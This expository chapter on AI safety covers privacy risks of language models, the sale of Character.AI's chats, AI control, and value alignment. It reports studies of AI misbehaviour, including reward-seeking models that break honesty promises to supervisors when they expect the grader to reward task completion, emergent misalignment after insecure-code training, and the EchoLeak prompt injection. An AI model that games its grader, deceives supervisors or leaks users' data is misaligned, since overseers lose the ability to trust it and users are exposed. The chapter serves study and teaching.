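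## Privacy of people whose data the system holds

Privacy means keeping others from improperly learning, inferring or passing on information about people. It overlaps with security, since a thief who copies a clinic's patient files violates both. But security keeps out people who have no right to the data, and people who do have that right can also violate privacy. The clinic may hold a patient's record lawfully and still do wrong by giving it to an insurer. Secrets that aren't about people, such as a developer's model weights, involve only security.

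### Four ways for information to escape

| Route | Example | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats training data | One patient's history appears in a letter to another | No, though an attacker can make it more likely |
| The model reveals whose data it was trained on | An employer works out that an applicant's file helped train an addiction clinic's model | Yes, because somebody has to test for it |
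| The model infers something nobody disclosed | A user asks who wrote a set of anonymous posts, and the model names the writer | It needs someone to ask, but the model works as designed |
| An agent passes on what it reads | The clinic's assistant books a taxi and tells the driver what the patient is being treated for | No, though a planted instruction can also cause it |

The first two routes depend on what the model learned in training, so a developer can reduce them by changing the data or the training method. The other two can occur even if the model has memorised nothing about the person.

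### Memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training has given it an unusually high probability of producing that passage. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why a match between a model's output and its training data isn't enough to prove either. The model may have copied the words from the prompt, or guessed a predictable ending. One earlier method counted a sentence as extracted if a prompt shorter than the sentence could produce it. When applied to the model Llama 2 13B, the method counted a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as extracted, but it also counted something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

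Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it wrote the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having seen it. The test can't show that a model hasn't memorised a passage, however, because a passage it doesn't produce from one prompt might appear with another.

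A model can also memorise text that nobody could extract. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage, because the model assigned even lower probabilities to comparable unseen text. No attacker could draw enough samples to see such a passage. But someone with the weights and a copy of a private letter can calculate the letter's probability directly, and may learn that it was in the training data.

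*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and notes that repetition in the data makes memorisation more likely. Commercial products don't reliably prevent their models from reproducing memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting text from four such products, two of which (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) required no jailbreak. The experiment used only 14 books, and well-known books probably appear many times in training data, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same products would reproduce a personal letter that appeared once.

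### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, such as a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other doesn't. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

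Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), is an allowance for exceptions that developers try to keep close to zero.

Suppose an observer studies the trained model to find out whether a person's record was in the data. If δ is zero, nothing the observer sees can multiply the odds that the record was included by more than e^ε. If the observer starts from even odds, the probability they assign to the record being included can't rise above e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

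| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

These are worst cases, and a real observer will usually learn less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee by itself rules out very little.

To train a model this way, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, adds up the changes and then adds random noise. Scaling limits each example's influence, and the noise hides what influence remains. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used this method to train an open-weight model of the same name with 1 billion weights. Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences of text so that patterns common to many of them could stand out from the noise. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most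 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. In a test on roughly a million samples of training text, the researchers detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some.

That guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person, whose name may appear in hundreds of sequences. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the limit on the change in the odds rises from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million).

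Privacy also reduced the model's accuracy considerably. The first three rows below come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, who had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
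|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. It looks worse than that on the science articles, where it did only about as well as GPT-2, even though it had probably trained on them and they were all written after GPT-2's training. Gemma 3 is newer than VaultGemma and differs from it in more than privacy. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many weights, also did much better on both sets of articles.

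Some loss is unavoidable because the method is supposed to hide facts that appear in only one record. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. Models trained with differential privacy also tended to make false statements about facts they had not learned. A hospital that trained a model this way might protect its patients' addresses but lose information about a rare side effect of a drug, since both appear in only a few records.

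### Inference about individuals

Differential privacy is not meant to stop inferences that don't depend on a person's own record. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about any smoker, including one who refused to take part. Similarly, a model can identify who wrote an anonymous post even if neither the post nor the writer was in its training data.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well AI agents could identify people from their anonymized posts. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

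At those rates, an attacker could investigate 1,000 accounts for at most $4,000, identify about 670 people and wrongly name about 74 others. The wrong answers can also do harm if an employer or a stalker acts on them. Precision would fall if many targets had no public profile, because any name the agent gave for them would be wrong.

The 338 users were also easier targets than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their real names may not be careful about what else they post. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, but the researchers had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

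In a further experiment, they replaced the searching agent with a fixed series of steps that matched Hacker News accounts to a set of LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of its answers had to be right, this method found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method without a language model. It did much worse at linking the accounts of people who had posted in different film forums on Reddit, finding 2.8% of the matches, while the older method found none.

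A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but this took hours, which protected anyone not worth that much effort. It now takes less effort, so removing names from a dataset before publishing it or giving it to an AI company offers much less protection than it did.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy by the norms of the setting in which people share information. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if treatment requires it. The doctor would violate the norm by telling the patient's employer, even over a secure connection.

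Differential privacy doesn't capture this, because its formula has no term for who receives the information or for what purpose. A referral letter depends entirely on one patient's record, so it offers no differential privacy, but the patient wants it sent. A clinic could also train a model on patients' messages with ε = 1 and sell it to a company that advertises alcohol. The company would learn little about any one patient, but the patients shared those messages for treatment. Differential privacy also may not protect a secret that appears in many records. If 20 relatives mention the same family illness in their messages, a model may learn about the illness even if the influence of each message is limited.

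Contextual integrity gives the better account of what goes wrong with agents. The clinic's assistant needs to tell a taxi company a patient's name, address and appointment time, but not the diagnosis. All of these may be in the same file, which the clinic has authorised the assistant to read. A tester can build similar cases that mix details the task requires with details it doesn't, and count how often the unnecessary ones appear in outgoing messages. The tester must also check that the taxi was booked, since an assistant that never sent anything would get a perfect privacy score. An agent that sends 200 messages a day and overshares in only 1% of them will do so about 730 times a year.

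An attacker can use the same access. In their survey of agentic AI, Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Qi and colleagues also warn that giving an agent more memory can make it more useful but also increase the privacy risk. If the clinic's assistant remembers every patient, a detail from one conversation can surface in another months later.

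Limiting access helps against both accidents and attacks. The clinic could give the booking tool only the fields it needs, so that it never receives the diagnosis. But somebody has to decide which fields each task needs, and the norms are often less clear than in the taxi example. For example, a patient's daughter who phones to ask about a test result may be the patient's carer, or she may be someone the patient has stopped speaking to.

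### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and sought buyers for its assets, including its users' conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information for money. The US Justice Department called the policy "ambiguous" in a filing, because it also suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. Smalley (2026) adds in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot assured users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission, a promise it had no power to keep.

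Character.AI's data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin reports that the data included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists. An early $10 million sale contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be moved without users' further consent, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

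Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that the buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The states had already persuaded the court to order an independent review of the sale's effect on privacy (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

On 2 December the company named the winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the service running, that user data will move with the platform so people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled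 for 7 and 8 December.

The privacy risk here comes from the sale of the data, not from a hacker, a model repeating its training data, or an agent sending a message to the wrong person. Differential privacy would not help, because the buyer gets the actual conversations. Under contextual integrity, the company can reasonably argue that little changes if the same service keeps the same chats for the same purpose. Some users would presumably be more upset to lose their histories than to have a new company store them. But the company's argument depends on binding the buyer to the old terms, which the states said the contract failed to do. Excluding minors also depends on knowing who they are, and a child who gave a false age may still count as an adult. The surest protection would have been to delete the most sensitive chats long before the bankruptcy, so that they could not be sold.

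### Monitoring for misuse

The Character.AI sale also included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it had flagged, according to Constantin. Companies produce such records when they look for users who are in danger or dangerous. To detect misuse that no single request reveals, a company has to examine conversations and keep some of them, which it can then leak, sell or hand to a government.

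False alarms make the conflict worse. The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues tested at Anthropic flagged 1% of harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and a similar monitor catches 94 of those. It will also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Employees who read everything it flagged would read more than 1,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

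A second automated check can reduce that number, and the company can delete unflagged conversations quickly and let only a few trained people read the rest. But quick deletion makes it harder to spot a plan that someone spreads over several months. The clinic faces the same problem with its logs, on a smaller scale. An investigator needs the logs to find out why a record leaked, but they are another copy of the patients' data, so Qi and colleagues call in their survey for removing personal details from logs where necessary.

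Running an open-weight model on the clinic's own computers keeps the records away from the developer, but it also means the developer can't notice when a clerk misuses the assistant. The clinic would have to do its own monitoring, and some clerks might object to that.

Automated reading also makes surveillance cheaper. No government could employ enough people to read everyone's messages, but it might be able to afford enough computers to do so. Someone could also change the instructions of a system that looks for people planning attacks so that it looks for people planning protests. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked how AI's ability to interpret phone calls, emails and camera footage should fit with the right to privacy. They listed this question under law and ethics rather than under research on robust AI.

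### When robustness increases leakage

Some defences against hostile inputs make it easier to tell whose data a model was trained on. Researchers first showed this in 2019 for adversarially trained image classifiers. Such a classifier learns to give the right answer for each training example and for everything close to it, so each example can have more influence on the trained model. The model may then resist attacks much better on images it trained on than on new ones, and that difference reveals which images were in its training data.

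Suppose an ordinary classifier correctly classifies 99% of its training images and 95% of new ones. An observer guesses that an image was in the training data whenever the classifier gets it right. If half the images were in the data, the observer will be right 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Suppose adversarial training instead produces a classifier that correctly classifies 95% of its training images after an attacker has altered them, but only 50% of altered new images. If the observer alters each image before applying the same rule, the guesses will be right 72.5% of the time.

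The effect depends on how differently the defence works on old and new images, so a defence that worked equally well on both would reveal nothing to this observer. More varied training data may narrow the gap, but medical datasets are often small, and the patients in them have the most to lose from a leak. Adding differential privacy would limit the leak directly but reduce accuracy further. A separate filter on requests and answers avoids the problem because it doesn't change the main model's training, but it has to read every conversation.

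## AI control, or whether the system tries to do the right thing

AI control deals with systems that are competently trying to do something other than what their operator wants, as the clinic's queue-clearing assistant was. It does not cover a system that misreads a form, follows a planted instruction or repeats a private letter while trying to do what its operator wants.

A more capable assistant usually misreads fewer forms, but it does more harm if its aim is wrong. If the aim is just to clear the queue, a weak assistant might send every patient the same useless reply, which the clerks would soon notice. A more capable one might write polite letters that discourage patients from writing again, and the clerks might mistake the shorter queue for a sign of success.

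The problem resembles what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two such problems in building advanced AI. One is between the people who pay for a system and the developers they hire. The other, which he called the second principal-agent problem, is between the developers and the system they build. AI control grew out of this second problem.

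A clinic can protect itself against a careless developer by asking for references, writing penalties into the contract and suing. These remedies have little effect on the assistant, which has no money or licence to lose. But the developer can do things to the assistant that no employer can do to an employee, such as test it on thousands of simulated working days and change its weights if the results are bad. This helps only if the assistant's behaviour in simulation predicts its behaviour on real working days.

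### When the stated objective is wrong

In 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrated a badly stated objective with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it may dump dirt on the floor to collect it again.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dust it collects, and 100 grams settle in a room each day. A robot that cleans the floor once a day earns 100 points. A robot that dumps 50 grams and collects them again every ten minutes earns 7,200 points a day, and the floor is dirty for much of that time. With a stronger motor that halves the length of each cycle, it earns 14,400 points and the floor is no cleaner. A robot too simple to open its dust container would have left the room clean under the same objective.

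The developer could subtract a point for each gram the robot dumps, so that it gains nothing by dumping dirt and collecting it again. But the robot could still knock over a plant pot and collect the soil without a penalty, because that soil was never in its container. Scoring the cleanliness of the floor would fix both problems, but the robot could then gain by keeping people out of the room. Each correction only removes a trick that somebody has thought of, and a more capable robot is more likely to find new ones.

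Instead of writing such an objective, developers often have people or another model score the results. The gap is then between work that looks good to the scorer and work that is good. It may be small when the scorer can easily check the work, such as whether a floor is clean, and large when checking takes more skill than the scorer has.

### When the system learns a different goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

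The agent still dodged obstacles well on the new levels, but it used its skills to pursue a goal that nobody had intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If the agent had started falling into pits, it would have had a robustness problem instead.

Training couldn't correct the mistake, because running right and going for the coin earned the same reward on every training level. If the developers moved the coin in 1% of the levels, an agent that goes for the coin would get it every time and one that runs right would get it 99% of the time, so the wrong goal would reduce the agent's reward by only 1%. Moving the coin in half the levels would make the difference much larger. To do either, the developers must first suspect that the agent might confuse the coin with the right-hand side, and in a realistic job many things coincide with the right result.

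*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the CoinRun agent with a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. Both relied on a proxy that worked in training. But the classifier's error is better described as a failure of robustness, because the classifier only labels images and doesn't adjust its behaviour to bring about an outcome.

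What a system learns can also be much broader than its training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice. This broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a lesson on security, so the code alone can't explain the result. One explanation is that an assistant with generally bad intentions would also have written those examples, just as an agent that always runs to the right would have done well on the original levels of CoinRun.

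### Aiming for the reward itself

The score can serve as a stand-in for the intended goal in nearly every reinforcement learning task. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model has learned the wrong goal, even if an accurate grader leads it to behave well in training. If the grader is flawed, the model also has a reason to exploit the flaws.

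An accurate grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants, so watching the model won't reveal whether it is following the grader or the developer. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader to see whether their behaviour changed too. They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

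Instead, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles and company memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code. A second set of about the same size said that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on both sets and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed AI systems acting on these preferences, so the models had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

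The opposing preference matters because early trials without it had failed. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that writes code to the grader's taste may simply have assumed that users share that taste. The final method measures

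gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please, which makes it unlikely that it finds reward-seeking in every model.

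They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The result changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

Those tests involved harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Another test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per case.

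| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and 68 in the later one, so the later version's honesty depended far more on expecting a reward. A tester who examined only models that expected a reward for honesty would have missed this and preferred the later version, which broke its promise in 9% of runs, compared with 24% for the earlier one.

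The differences are more informative than the rates, because all the documents discussed honesty and probably made the models more honest overall. The models were unfinished and had no safety training, the work mainly covered coding, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. In some settings the models often failed to recall the beliefs the researchers had tried to give them. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but they don't show how reward-seeking commercial models are.

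Other evidence suggests that o3 isn't the only model that behaves this way. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the model's internal activity during training. In around 5% of sampled episodes, this activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

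Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. If a developer penalises a model for breaking a promise, the model may come to value honesty, or it may learn only that this grader checks promises. Its behaviour in training improves either way, and the difference would appear when no grader was present or the model believed nobody could check. Some models might also seek reward only to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to their weights. These models would have no reason to keep seeking a grader's approval once it had no power over them.

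More varied training, the usual remedy for a failure like CoinRun's, may make matters worse here. In an invented example, the habit that suits each kind of task starts out 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the reward, or reward-seeking, and each attempt at a task where a strategy can work raises that strategy's weight by 1%. If the developer divides 1,000 attempts between two kinds of task, each habit gains from 500 of them and reward-seeking gains from all 1,000. The likelihood of reward-seeking relative to each habit rises about 145-fold, which is too little to close the initial gap. With ten kinds of task, each habit gains from only 100 attempts, and the relative likelihood of reward-seeking rises about 7,700-fold, so it ends up several times as likely as each habit.

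*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a more careful mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If the prediction holds for leading models, moving the coin around would stop an agent from learning to run right but might also teach it to look for whatever earns points. The o3 results are compatible with this, but they come from a single training run and don't separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

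### Motivation and competence

In April 2018 Christiano proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Suppose A believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned under this definition because it was trying to do what H wanted. Learning that H prefers oranges would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned system could also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build another AI system that turned out not to be aligned.

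In a comment on that proposal, Rohin Shah contrasted two ways of dividing the work. Researchers could define the behaviour they want and then find out how to optimise for it, or they could give a system good motivation and then make it competent. Shah preferred to start with motivation because a well-motivated system would still make mistakes, but they seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Strongly optimising for even a slightly wrong definition can have terrible results, as with the vacuum cleaner's points. Shah also noted that people can sincerely try to help one another, although nobody can write down exactly what another person wants. Shah acknowledged, however, that "motivation" is an informal idea and that the mathematics of optimisation is much better developed.

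Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that this moves urgent problems out of "alignment" and makes them look less important. Dai's examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. An aligned system could also damage people's values while trying to help, by making moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, or by giving people new powers faster than they could learn to use them well.

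Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't implicitly set priorities, and that he should not have called the excluded problems "much less urgent" in his post. But he still wanted a separate name for the problem of motivation so that people could compare its importance with that of the other problems.

Shah defended the ranking for most cases, arguing that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Shah was less optimistic about manipulation, because a defender needs to be very competent from the start, but thought that problem was further away. Dai answered that a system can't tell which actions have a high impact unless it already knows a good deal about what matters, and that if it is very unsure, almost any action might count as high-impact. Alex Turner replied that a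 system could instead avoid changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, even randomly chosen ones, and reported experiments in which this produced suitably cautious behaviour.

They also disagreed about how far society could solve these problems without new technical work. Shah hoped that people would agree to hold back technologies that might corrupt their values. Dai asked why this didn't also make research on motivation less urgent, since people could agree to delay AI until they had solved the problem of motivation. Shah answered that it is easier to set rules for something that hasn't begun than to stop something already under way. The distinction is reasonable, but it gets weaker as AI systems spread, and it gives no reason to expect an agreement in time.

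Vanessa Kosoy disputed the claim that well-meant mistakes would be small. In Kosoy's example, a system called Alpha comes to believe that it is inside a simulation run by a hostile AI. In the simulated world, the user would approve of some irreversible action. Alpha takes the action because it believes the user wants it, and this causes a catastrophe in the real world. Shah found this possible but surprising, especially if the developers had also trained Alpha to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction. Shah thought it would be hard to call Alpha aligned at all if it could predict that the real user would say no.

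Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, and that Shah had conceded that good intentions weren't enough by appealing to corrigibility. Shah still saw no argument that such a failure was more likely than a system pursuing something people didn't want. Kosoy thought even an unlikely risk could be urgent if the harm was great enough and a solution would take long enough to find.

The objection also applies to more ordinary cases than simulations. A well-meaning system in charge of a country's electricity could do enormous harm because of an ordinary false belief. Shah's case is strongest for systems that act in small steps and ask before doing anything they can't undo, and weaker for systems with large, irreversible powers, however good their motives.

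Kosoy also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between a wrong belief about what the user wants and a wrong goal. For example, a system that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour may start from bad assumptions about how people behave. It may then infer preferences that have nothing to do with the real ones and pursue them skilfully. One could describe this system as trying to do what the user wants, or as trying to do something else entirely.

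Shah agreed that the line was fuzzy, but expected that someone with all the information could usually tell which side a system fell on. Shah would not have called this system aligned, and thought it especially clear that it wasn't corrigible. This suggests testing a system by correcting it and seeing what happens. The assistant that buys apples should switch to oranges once H mentions them. If it keeps buying apples, or pretends to have switched, calling its goal a mistaken belief no longer helps predict what it will do.

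Even with such a test, it can be unclear which system to test. Dai imagined a well-meaning imitation of a human that consults a very powerful question-answering machine and carelessly asks a question that sets the machine working towards something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want the harm. But the imitation and the machine together were no longer trying to do what the user wanted, and Shah later said that the combination, if it had to be classed, failed on motivation. Christiano described the combined system as unaligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. An AI product made of several models may therefore be aligned in some situations and not in others, even if the model that talks to the user always tries to do what the user wants.

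### From "control" to "alignment"

Christiano first called the problem "AI control" because Bostrom had written about "the control problem". He used "alignment" for building systems that share human values. In a 2017 email discussion between Christiano and several people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" as a name for Bostrom's second principal-agent problem. Christiano adopted the name, though he later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended.

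The new term covered slightly less than the old one. Bostrom's control problem is how to cope with the possibility that an AI system's preferences differ from its operator's, and one way is to confine the system to a secure computer. Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out confinement because confining a system doesn't change its preferences. The boundary wasn't firm even in 2018. Christiano mentioned another discussion that April whose participants had more or less settled on a wording that included confinement, reasoning that the choice made little practical difference to the research.

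Dai thought Christiano's meaning of "AI alignment" was the newer one. Arbital, a website that carried much of MIRI's writing on the subject, defined AI alignment as the whole study of how to develop advanced AI that produces good outcomes. Christiano pointed to an earlier MIRI text that called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered close to his own definition. He also argued that a definition that covered every kind of good outcome would include ordinary improvements in a system's ability to predict the world.

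Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment" for the narrow meaning. People later began using "control" again, but to mean limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. This includes confining the system, which Christiano's definition of alignment had left out.

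## Value alignment, or whether the system shares human preferences

Value alignment, the narrowest of the three problems, means building AI systems that share human preferences or values.

Arbital's *AI alignment* credits the phrase "value alignment problem" to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell complains that AI researchers had taken a system's goal as given and worked only on pursuing it better. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips might invent astonishing technology to turn everything within reach into paper clips, but its decisions would be stupid, however well they served that goal.

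Russell has also given a mathematical reason why leaving something out of a goal can be so harmful. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system controls ten quantities, but its objective depends on only six. The system will often push the other four to extremes if that improves the objective even slightly, so if one of the four is the nurses' rest, the nurses may get none.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses "value" to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". This is broader than the moral principles that "values" suggests in ordinary speech, so he recommends talking about preferences to avoid confusion. Gardels quotes the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*.

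### How a system gets values, and which ones

Value alignment involves a technical question, how a system acquires values, and a normative question, which values it should acquire and whose. The philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that researchers can answer the first question now and simply add the chosen values later. Reinforcement learning makes a system maximise a total, which suits moral theories that add up benefits better than theories based on rights. A right is supposed to hold however many people would gain from breaking it. But suppose a clinic's assistant loses 1,000 points for sharing a patient's record without permission and gains one point for each other person who benefits. If 2,000 people would benefit, the assistant will share the record.

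Russell answers the question "whose values?" by arguing that a machine should learn a separate model of each person's preferences, instead of having a single set of values installed. It should treat every model as uncertain and incomplete. If it maximised the sum of everyone's utility (how well the outcome satisfies each person's preferences), an action that affected only one community would reflect that community's values. Russell accepts that conflicts between people need trade-offs, but points out that this is true whoever makes the decision.

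Adding up people's preferences works better when they merely differ than when they conflict. Suppose opening a clinic in the evening is worth 3 points to each of 10 patients and takes 5 points from each of 7 staff. The total is −5, so the clinic stays shut. If the system measured patients' preferences on a scale twice as long, the total would be +25 and the clinic would open. We can't tell from the choices people make for themselves how one person's points compare with another's, so somebody has to make a moral decision about how to compare them.

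### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models often teach preferences by comparison. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is usually easier than giving each answer a mark. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score r such that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller chooses one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.13 if the chosen answer scored 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scored 2 points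 lower.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means only that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best balance is reached when each answer's probability is its earlier probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model was equally likely to give answers A and B, and A scores 1 point higher because 73% of people prefer it. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.995% of the time, even though 27% of people prefer B.

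The formula relies on the strong assumptions that one number can sum up how good an answer is and that this number is the same for everyone. It also gives testable predictions. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each pair differs in score by about 1. A and C then differ by about 2, so 88% of people should prefer A to C.

Real preferences can be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A patient might choose one clinic over a second because it is cheaper, the second over a third because it is nearer, and the third over the first because its doctors are better.

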